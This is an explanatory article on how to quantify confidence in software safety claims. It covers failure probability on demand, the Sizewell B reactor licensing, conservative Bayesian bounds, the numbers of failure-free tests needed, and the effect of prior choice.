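# Conservative Bayesian inference and confidence arguments in safety assurance cases

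## What a safety case claims and what confidence in it means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a similar definition, but adds that the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write safety cases for regulators, who use them to decide whether a system may run. When the argument is about security or another property, engineers usually call it an assurance case.

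Any safety case can be wrong, because the evidence may be weaker than it looks, an assumption may fail, or a conclusion may not follow from its premises. A reader therefore needs to know both what the case claims and how far to believe it. Conservative Bayesian inference and confidence arguments are methods for making that degree of belief explicit. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that practitioners are frequently left asking whether they are confident in the claims of their own case. Researchers have published many methods for assessing confidence, but they know little about how engineers use them.

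### Claim, argument and evidence

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a case into claims, evidence, and the argument that joins them. For example, a reactor's protection system reads temperatures and pressures and must shut the reactor down when a reading passes its limit. Each occasion on which the system has to act is a demand. The top claim of its safety case might be that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000.

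Narrower claims support that one. One subclaim might be that the specification lists every condition that requires a shutdown, with a hazard analysis as evidence. Another might be that the program meets the specification, supported by static analysis, in which tools examine the code without running it. The case might also claim that the installed system responded correctly to a long series of simulated demands, and cite the test log.

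The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the top claim, and each step needs its own justification. For example, a program can match its specification and still be dangerous because the specification left something out. Static analysis showing that the program matches its specification then gives little support to the top claim, however well it was done.

Some evidence also bears on the top claim more directly than the rest. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) usually prefer direct evidence to indirect in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a study group on British nuclear safety. Reliability measured in realistic operation may carry more weight than evidence that the tests covered the code thoroughly. Records of a careful development process are also indirect, since good processes sometimes produce bad programs.

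### Why software has a failure probability

The figure in the top claim is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. This measure suits systems that spend most of their time waiting to act. For a system that works continuously, such as aircraft flight control, engineers state a failure rate per hour instead.

Some software experts once rejected failure probabilities for programs. They argued that hardware breaks at unpredictable moments but software fails "systematically", meaning that an input that makes a program fail once will make it fail every time until somebody removes the fault. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recalled in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) how hard it had been thirty years earlier to persuade these experts that probability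 applied to software.

Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that "systematic" describes the fault, not the sequence of failures that a user sees. The same input always produces the same outcome, but nobody can predict when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive. Nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are either, because engineers who knew would have repaired the fault.

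Suppose that 10,000 different demands are equally likely and that the program mishandles 5 of them. The program is deterministic, but the next demand has a 5 in 10,000 chance of being one it mishandles. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is therefore 0.0005, which satisfies the claim of 1 in 1,000. The pfd depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs in real use. At another plant, where each of the five mishandled demands occurred ten times as often as each of the other demands, the same code would have a pfd of about 0.005 and the claim would be false.

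Not everyone accepts the statistics that engineers use to estimate software reliability. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute the assumption that the chance of success is the same on every run. One of their example programs has a 16-bit counter that wraps round to zero, so it works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail on the next run. Another mishandles 29 February and can run for almost four years without a mistake. Standards also differ. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing of software, whereas the aviation standard DO-178C does not accept failure rates for software.

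These examples seriously weaken any forecast that treats runs of a program as independent trials with the same probability of failure. An assessor of a protection system must give reasons to think that no such counter carries over from one demand to the next. But an assessor who has not found the counter still does not know when the program will fail, and has to express that uncertainty in some way.

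### Chance in the world and doubt in the assessor

Engineers call chance in the world aleatory uncertainty. In the example of the 10,000 demands, it concerns which demand comes next, and it would remain even if the assessor knew all five faults. Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of the world. It concerns the pfd, since in a real case nobody knows whether the program mishandles 5 demands, 50, or none. Testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not change the pfd unless someone changes the program as a result.

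Confidence is the assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. When the claim itself contains a probability, the statement has one probability inside another, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) acknowledges can be confusing. For example, if the claim is that at most 1 ball in 1,000 in a bag is red, someone who has drawn a few thousand balls and seen no red may be 99 percent sure of it, while someone who has drawn only ten from the same bag has hardly any reason to be.

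"A pfd of at most 1 in 1,000, with 99 percent confidence" means that the assessor sees 1 chance in 100 that the system is worse than claimed, perhaps much worse. It does not mean that the system works 99 percent of the time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* defines the number slightly differently, as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. This can differ from the probability that the claim is true, because a poor argument may have a true conclusion. The truth of the claim is what matters to someone deciding whether to run a reactor.

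Some doubt about a safety claim nearly always remains. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that even the best analysts cannot be 100 percent confident that the probability of an accident is below a stated figure. Bishop and colleagues allow rare exceptions, such as a system small enough to test exhaustively.

### How evidence changes confidence

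Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. The assessor's probabilities before seeing the test record are the prior, and those afterwards are the posterior. To get the posterior, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a protection system is good, with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, and a 10 percent chance that something went wrong in development and the pfd is 1 in 100. The assessor's prior confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 is then 90 percent. The system now handles 100 realistic test demands without a failure. To see the effect, we can imagine 1,000 such systems.

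| | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Number out of 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of passing 100 demands | 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 |
| Number that pass | 891 | 37 |

Of the 928 systems that pass, 891 are good, so posterior confidence is 96 percent. If the run had lasted 300 demands, confidence would be 99.4 percent. Here a failure changes confidence far more than a success does. A single failure on the first demand would have cut confidence from 90 percent to about 8 percent.

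A real pfd can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior becomes a curve f(p) over all those values. After n failure-free demands the posterior curve is

f(p | n failure-free demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that a system with pfd p passes all n tests, and the integral does the rescaling.

The result depends on the prior, which is difficult to establish. In the example above, an assessor who began with 50 percent confidence would have 73 percent after the same 100 tests, rather than 96 percent. Bishop and colleagues note that it is hard to get even one or two points on the prior curve from experts, let alone the whole curve.

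### The licensing of Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor in the east of England, which the British regulator licensed in the 1990s. Its primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, with identical copies in four redundant channels. A much simpler hard-wired secondary system provided backup. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament that the regulator would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

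The original requirement for the primary system was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, or 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The regulator thought this was about the most anyone could claim for software. In 1991 it had judged that a system could reach this level by meeting a stringent "special case procedure", but that demonstrating 10⁻⁵ was impracticable with the techniques of the day.

There was plenty of evidence, but much of it was indirect. It came from the production process, from testing, and from a static analysis with a tool called MALPAS, which Littlewood describes as the largest exercise of its type ever attempted. The analysis fell short of complete verification and failed on some of the more complex code. The tests were intensive but did not reproduce the mix of demands the reactor would generate in operation, so nobody could estimate the pfd directly from them. The industry's experts could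 not agree that the evidence supported a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with enough confidence.

A review of the plant's wider safety case relaxed the figure that the software had to meet, showing that 10⁻³ would be enough for the primary system. This was partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim, which Littlewood and colleagues give as 10⁻⁴. The secondary system was not a late addition, since Hansard (1989) records a minister describing it to Parliament.

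The regulator accepted a pfd of 10⁻³ on the evidence it had. Some people thought it should also have had statistical tests, using simulated demands in realistic proportions. These tests would have increased confidence in the same claim rather than supported a claim of a better pfd. Littlewood and colleagues could find "no objective basis" for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

After the reactor was licensed, engineers ran tests of this kind, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence. *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) points out that the tests were run on only one of the four hardware divisions. This matters less for software faults than it might seem, because the divisions run identical copies of the software and a fault in one copy is in all of them. Although the results were favourable,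 they could not show how much confidence in the figure the regulator had been entitled to when it made its decision.

### The questions left over

Bishop and colleagues list questions to which the Sizewell B process gave no clear answer. The main ones are these:

- How confident was the assessor in the 10⁻³ that the regulator finally accepted, and how confident did the regulator need to be?
- How confident was the assessor in the original 10⁻⁴, and how far short did that fall?
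- Did being "sufficiently confident" in 10⁻³ entitle engineers to treat it as true in calculations for the whole plant?
- If it meant something like 99 percent confidence, what became of the other 1 percent?

That 1 percent cannot be ignored, because a small doubt can account for most of the risk if the system might be very bad. At one stage the reasoning at Sizewell B seems to have been that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ made 10⁻³ cautious enough to treat as certain. Whether that tenfold margin was enough depends on how much doubt "reasonable" covers, which nobody had quantified.

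The study group chaired by Littlewood, which reported in 1998, wanted regulators to write the level of confidence into their guidance. Its discussions also produced a more specific proposal, modelled on a principle of British safety regulation. Operators must already make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of a further reduction is out of proportion to the gain. Under the proposal, they should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) that they had reached the required level of safety. ALARP governs what an operator builds, but it left assessors to judge how much evidence was needed to show that the result was good enough. Under ACARP, the dispute over statistical testing at Sizewell B would at least have been a recognisable question of whether the added confidence was worth the cost of the tests.

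Bishop and colleagues reported that nobody had taken up the proposal by 2011, although a similar idea had entered British nuclear regulation under another name. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors, calls for independent "confidence building" alongside proof of excellent production. It describes this as a thorough and "reasonably practicable" assessment of whether the system is fit for its purpose, and leaves the detailed scope and rigour to judgement. Guidance on autonomous systems in the University of York's *Sufficient confidence* likewise treats the required level of confidence as a subjective matter that people in some fields may have to settle case by case.

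Researchers have responded to these open questions in two ways. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a few beliefs, adds the test record, and calculates the worst result compatible with both. In a confidence argument, the assessor gives reasons to trust the evidence, assumptions and inferences of a safety case.

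## Choosing the claim and the confidence it must carry

A requirement such as "a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000, with 99 percent confidence" requires two choices. The first is the tolerated failure probability, y, which sets how much risk is acceptable. It depends on how often demands arise, what happens if the system misses one, and what other protection the plant has. The second is the required confidence, 1 − x, where x is the doubt. It sets how sure the assessor must be that the pfd is no higher than y, and it depends on the consequences of a mistaken assessment and how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

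### How doubt adds to risk

Someone deciding whether to run a plant wants to know the chance that the protection system will fail on the next demand. That chance depends on both the claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the confidence in the claim. Suppose two systems each have a pfd equal to the claimed figure if the claim is true, and 1 in 100 if it is false.

| | System A | System B |
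|---|---|---|
| Claimed pfd | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence in the claim | 90% | 99% |
| Risk from the case where the claim is true | 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 | 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 |
| Risk from the case where it is false | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00100 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00010 |
| Expected pfd | 0.00109 | 0.00109 |

The strong claim held weakly (A) and the weak claim held strongly (B) give the same expected pfd. More testing might remove most of A's risk, because nearly all of it comes from doubt. Nearly all of B's risk comes from failures that the assessor already expects, which only a better system would reduce. A is also more likely to avoid failure over a long life, with about an 81 percent chance of getting through 1,000 demands without one, compared with about 36 percent for B.

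The calculation in the table is an instance of a general formula:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

Here P_ok is the probability that the safety argument is right, R_ok is the risk if it is right, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) use this formula, with different letters, in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*.

Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure of an argument for a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and that the pfd is 10⁻¹ if the argument is wrong. The expected pfd is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.005. That is 50 times the claimed figure, and 98 percent of it comes from the 5 percent doubt. Claiming 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence would reduce the expected pfd by less than 2 percent, while halving the doubt would nearly halve it.

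R_not-ok is the hard number to find, because a safety argument seldom shows how bad the system would be if the argument failed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a claim of 10⁻⁶ held with 90 percent confidence. If nothing is known about the other 10 percent, the real risk could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.1. They point out that some new airliners and reactors have turned out less safe than their approved safety cases claimed, and give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a disaster after approval.

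### The worst case from a single belief

An assessor who cannot estimate R_not-ok can still calculate an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the assessor states only one belief, that the pfd is at most y with confidence 1 − x. Many prior curves f(p) fit that belief. For each of them, the probability of failure on the next demand is the mean of the curve:

E(P) = ∫₀¹ p f(p) dp

To find the largest possible mean, we can split the curve at y. The part at or below y has total probability 1 − x, and no value in it exceeds y, so it adds at most (1 − x)y to the mean. The part above y has total probability x, and no pfd can exceed 1, so it adds at most x. Therefore

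E(P) ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The mean reaches this limit when the assessor assigns probability 1 − x to a pfd of exactly y and probability x to a pfd of 1. The system is then only just as good as claimed if the claim is true, and fails on every demand if the claim is false. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) published the bound in *Confidence*, and Bishop and colleagues developed it in 2011. Engineers can use x + y − xy as if it were the true pfd in the safety calculation for a whole plant, knowing that it is not too optimistic given the stated belief.

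For a claim of 1 in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence, the bound is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099, or about 1 in 91. An assessor with no other information would have to allow for a pfd about 11 times the one claimed.

The bound also makes it possible to check the reasoning at Sizewell B, where reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ seemed to justify treating 10⁻³ as certain. Setting y to 0.0001 and the bound to 0.001 gives

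x = (0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009

The assessor therefore needs 99.91 percent confidence in 10⁻⁴ before using 10⁻³ as the pfd. With 99 percent confidence, the assessor would have to use about 0.0101, roughly ten times higher than 10⁻³. The informal reasoning can be valid, but it requires far more confidence than most people would take "reasonable" to mean.

The bound applies only to the next demand. Bishop and colleagues warn that the prior that is most pessimistic for one measure is not generally the most pessimistic for another, so an assessor interested in whether the system will survive many demands has to find the most pessimistic prior again for that question.

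### Why a stronger claim cannot remove the doubt

We can rewrite the bound as x + y(1 − x). The second term cannot be negative, so the bound is never lower than x. Reducing y makes the claim stronger, but this gives no protection if the claim is false.

Three beliefs that each give a bound of 10⁻³ show how little a stronger claim helps:

| Claimed pfd | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| At most 10⁻³ | 100% |
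| At most 10⁻⁴ | 99.91% |
| Exactly zero | 99.90% |

Strengthening the claim from a pfd of 10⁻⁴ to perfection lowers the confidence needed to reach 10⁻³ by only a hundredth of a percentage point. An assessor with 99 percent confidence cannot reach 10⁻³ this way, even by claiming perfection.

Stricter requirements make this worse. For a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the assessor would need more than 99.999 percent confidence in a still stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts would be unlikely to express such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did. Bishop and colleagues mention far more demanding targets, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some flight-critical avionics and 10⁻¹² per hour for some railway signalling, and doubt that anyone could ever convincingly assert high confidence in them.

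The required confidence is so high mostly because the calculation assumes that a bad system fails every time. If the assessor could show that the claim of 10⁻⁴ is wrong by at most a factor of 100, so that the pfd cannot exceed 10⁻², the confidence needed to use 10⁻³ would fall from 99.91 percent to about 91 percent. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a limit of this kind but consider it harder to defend. Any doubt about the limit brings back the possibility of a system that always fails.

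Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest supporting such a limit with a "backup" argument, which makes a modest claim with higher confidence than the main argument. A record of successful demands also helps. Even one success rules out a system that fails every time, and a longer record relaxes the bound considerably.

### What standards and regulators specify

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For systems that act on demand, SIL 1 covers an average pfd between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, and each further level is ten times stricter. A pfd just below 1 in 1,000 falls in SIL 3. Bishop and colleagues found that the standard requires more evidence at higher levels but gives no guidance on how much evidence justifies a given confidence that a system meets its SIL.

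The standard does address confidence in some places. In the 1998 edition, Bloomfield and colleagues found a requirement of at least 70 percent confidence for hardware failure data and operating history, and examples at 95 and 99 percent for evidence from operating experience. The part on software contained no reference to confidence.

The same researchers calculated what a confidence near 70 percent would mean for a whole system. They modelled an assessor who thinks the most likely pfd is 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2, but whose uncertainty has a long tail towards higher values. When the assessor's confidence that the system is SIL 2 or better falls below about 67 percent, the mean pfd exceeds 0.01, which puts the system in SIL 1. This calculation does not use the worst-case prior, so extreme pessimism is not the only cause of the problem.

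Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90 percent confident of SIL 2 or better, yet the resulting pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. Their answers make a lopsided curve more plausible than a symmetrical one, although 12 people judging one system cannot show how experts behave in general.

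The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. According to Genorma's standards catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, voting on Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026. The new text revises the annex on systems "proven in use", which covers evidence from operating experience.

Bishop and colleagues report that the 2007 issue of Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 discusses high, medium and low confidence but gives only qualitative advice on interpreting them. The current code of practice for defence software, DSA's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), has a section on agreeing the extent and depth of the safety evidence.

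Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells inspectors in the December 2023 issue of its guide on computer-based safety systems to read failure probabilities as conservative estimates, "meaning a confidence level of 95 - 99%", unless the guide states otherwise. It also sets 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd an operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system. A claim of 10⁻³ with 99 percent confidence is within both limits.

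However, the guide does not require anyone to calculate that confidence for the software. It calls for a case based mainly on deterministic methods, such as checks of the code and the development process, supported by statistical testing where appropriate. An inspector may therefore accept a "high confidence" figure that rests largely on judgement.

The guide also allows a lower level of confidence in probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the failure probabilities of a plant's parts to estimate its overall risk. Analysts usually use best estimates for this, which the guide equates with 50 percent confidence. Best estimates can hide the effect of doubt. For System A above, the pfd at 50 percent confidence is 1 in 10,000, because the assessor is 90 percent sure of that figure. The expected pfd is eleven times higher, so an analyst who used the best estimate would leave out most of the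 risk.

ONR is also revising the general principles behind its guides. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) calls for enough conservatism to give "the required level of confidence" in safety claims, but doesn't quantify that level. It does put numbers on risk, for example by treating a risk of death from accidents above 1 in 10,000 per year for any individual as unacceptable. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) planned to publish the final principles by the end of 2026.

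### Whether regulation should fix a number

A required percentage would give operators and regulators a common meaning for "high confidence". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood a "fair chance" of success differently. They also think numbers are useful where standards have graded levels, because an assessor who accepts less evidence for a less dangerous item should have some idea of how much confidence they are giving up.

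Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a contrary example. Engineers were seriously concerned about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. A required confidence of 99 percent could do similar harm if assessors wrote it down because the rules demanded it.

There is also no obvious reason to require the same percentage for every system. *Assurance 2.0 (2020)*, a manifesto for the safety-case method that Bloomfield and Rushby use, makes the necessary confidence depend on the claim and the decision at hand. Higher confidence also makes testing more expensive. According to ONR's guide, supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 failure-free tests for 99 percent confidence and about 7,000 for 50 percent. The extra tests may be worth the expense for a reactor but not for a system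 whose failure would harm nobody.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini offer some less technical reasons why regulators treat a verified claim as true. Doing so is easier, and officials do not want to defend "gambling with people's lives". Many people accept that a safe system has a small probability of failing, but are uneasy when told that the probability is itself uncertain. The researchers add that the pretence might also protect the approval process from some forms of corruption. They still want regulators to acknowledge the doubt, because a realistic estimate of the risk should lead to better decisions.

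A fixed confidence level would not limit the risk by itself either. If an assessor knows only that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence, the expected pfd could be anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 91. Where it falls in that range depends on how far the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 if the claim is true, and how far above if the claim is false.

These objections apply more to setting a single percentage for all systems than to using numbers. A regulator could ask each operator for the claimed pfd, the confidence in it, and a justified limit on how high the pfd could be if the claim were wrong. Together these give an upper limit on the expected pfd, which the regulator could compare with what the plant needs. All three would still involve judgement, but a critic could see which one to challenge.

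## How many failure-free tests support a claim

Suppose a regulator wants 99 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, and the operator plans to support the claim by testing alone. The operator runs simulated demands in the proportions the plant would produce. About 4,600 demands without a failure are enough, provided that the tests are realistic and independent and the test oracle, which decides whether each response was correct, makes no mistakes.

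### The classical count

A system with pfd p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among systems that violate the claim, those with a pfd only just above 0.001 have the best chance of passing. The operator therefore chooses n so that even these would have at most a 1 percent chance:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9, so the test needs 4,603 demands. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor operator that volunteered for such a test and rounded the number up to 5,000.

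Confidence in this classical sense means that bad systems rarely pass, which is different from the probability that a particular system is good. If a firm built only systems with a pfd of 0.002, about 1 in 10,000 of them would pass the test, and every one that passed would still violate the claim.

### The count from a uniform prior

To get a probability that the claim is true, the assessor needs a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, f(p) = 1, which treats all values of the pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' theorem gives

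P(pfd ≤ 0.001) = ∫₀^0.001 (1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹

For 99 percent confidence, n + 1 must be at least 4,602.9, so 4,602 demands are enough. This is one fewer than the classical count because integrating (1 − p)ⁿ raises the exponent by one, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one successful test. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is exactly one even when the record contains failures.

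### What a stronger claim costs

For a small claimed pfd y and doubt x, the number of failure-free tests needed is close to −ln(x) / y. At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, which gives the "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

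| Claimed pfd | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% | Tests for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 690,773 |

Raising confidence in a claim takes fewer extra tests than strengthening the claim. Cutting the doubt from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes 50 percent more tests, whereas cutting the claimed pfd by the same factor takes ten times as many.

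### Why testing alone cannot reach the aircraft figures

If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Showing at 99 percent confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻³ per hour takes 4,605 failure-free hours. Showing that it is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rate associated with critical aircraft systems, takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years of running a single copy.

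The requirement itself is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would together have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

One argument about testing starts from a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. Under this prior, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). An assessor who has seen 1,000 failure-free hours can therefore give even odds on another 1,000, but would need to have seen a billion to give even odds on another billion.

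A more favourable prior helps only if the assessor can justify it. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants a 50 percent chance that a system will survive a million hours, after only 1,000 hours of failure-free testing. In one of their examples, the prior that produces this result already puts the chance at 46 percent, so the test adds only four percentage points.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) reaches the same conclusion by classical methods. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour flight, they calculate that one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they think cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

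They also examine two shortcuts. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment, assuming that the trend continued perfectly. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, they found that the mean time to failure increased less than fourfold while total running time increased nearly twelvefold.

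The other shortcut is to run three separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

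Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system with one input a day and a test time of a tenth of a second per input could be tested to the aircraft figure in 1.3 years. Protection systems are closer to this exception than flight controls, because real demands on them are rare and a simulator can produce demands back to back.

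Faster computers have also made longer tests feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. They mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁹. Showing this with 99 percent confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free demands. If each demand took one second to simulate, a single computer would need 146 years, but 1,000 computers would need less than two months. With that many tests, the main doubts would be about the test equipment and the oracle.

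Test flights are much harder to run in large numbers. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that an aircraft type might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, compared with 100 million to a billion flights over its life. At 99 percent confidence, 1,000 failure-free flights show only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 220 per flight.

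Littlewood and Strigini disagree with people who have used these results to defend certifying aircraft software without a failure probability. If there are only limited grounds for confidence before a system enters service, they want assessors to say so. Engineers can avoid needing such an extreme figure for the software by adding a simpler backup, as at Sizewell B.

### What to do after a failure

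A regulator will not normally license a protection system with a known fault, so a system that fails during testing must be repaired. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and require another 4,602 failure-free demands. This looks cautious because the operator gets no credit for earlier successes.

Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test after a repair can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure. A failure on the first demand may mean that the developers were careless or the design is too complicated, and repairing one fault changes neither. Unlimited restarts would also let a bad system pass eventually, even if nobody repaired anything. A system with a pfd of 0.0015 has about 1 chance in 1,000 of completing any one run of 4,602 demands without failure.

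Their alternative is to keep the whole record and assume that the repair left the pfd unchanged. With a uniform prior, 99 percent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ takes a total of 6,635 demands if one has failed, 8,402 if two have failed and 10,041 if three have. The order of the failures does not affect these totals, which helps when engineers run, for example, all the pipe-break scenarios together. They must then finish the whole batch before applying the rule.

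Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, which sets a target for the probability of no failures in a given number of future demands. A target of 99.01 percent for the next 46 demands also takes 4,602 tests if none fails, but 9,229 in total if one does. The following table compares the number of further failure-free tests needed after a first failure.

| First failure occurs on demand | Restarting the count | 99% confidence in 10⁻³ | 99.01% chance of surviving the next 46 |
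|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Restarting is more lenient than the rule for 10⁻³ if the failure comes before demand 2,033, and stricter if it comes later. The survival rule always requires more tests than a restart. With a uniform prior, the expected pfd after r failures in n demands is (r + 1) / (n + 2), so the first failure doubles the numerator and the operator has to roughly double the number of demands to bring the expected pfd back down. The survival rule also depends on how far the pfd might exceed 10⁻³, which a 99 percent confidence bound does not reflect.

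Littlewood and Wright defend the pessimistic assumption that a successful repair brings no improvement because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the pfd, and individual faults' contributions can differ by several orders of magnitude. However, they admit that their rules do not cover repairs that introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so even the larger counts are not fully conservative.

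An operator who wants to restart the count therefore needs a separate argument. It should give reasons to believe that the repair worked without causing other damage, and that the failure was not a sign of wider problems in the program. Rerunning the old tests may show that the original failure is gone, but it gives much weaker evidence about new damage or wider problems.

### How much depends on the prior

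The uniform prior encodes a definite and rather pessimistic belief, although it is sometimes called an "ignorance" prior. It assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the pfd being above 1 in 1,000, and a 50 percent probability to the system failing on more than half of its demands. Few engineers would believe this of a protection system that had reached its final tests.

Assessors with better information often use a Beta prior, a curve proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ whose shape is set by a and b. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each failure adds 1 to a, and each success adds 1 to b. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, compare three Beta priors with the same expected pfd of 10⁻⁴. Dividing each b by ten adapts these priors to the claim of 10⁻³, so all three assessors start with an expected pfd of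 about 1 in 1,000.

| Prior | Confidence in 10⁻³ before testing | Confidence after 1,000 failure-free demands | Expected pfd after those demands | Failure-free demands needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2000) | 59% | 80% | 1 in 1,500 | 4,635 |
| Beta(1, 1000) | 63% | 86% | 1 in 2,000 | 3,603 |
| Beta(0.1, 100) | 83% | 98% | 1 in 11,000 | about 1,490 |

Two assessors start with the same expected probability of failure on demand (pfd). After the same 1,000 failure-free tests, one has 20 percent doubt about the claim and the other has 2 percent, and their expected pfds differ by a factor of seven. One needs three times as many tests as the other to reach 99 percent confidence.

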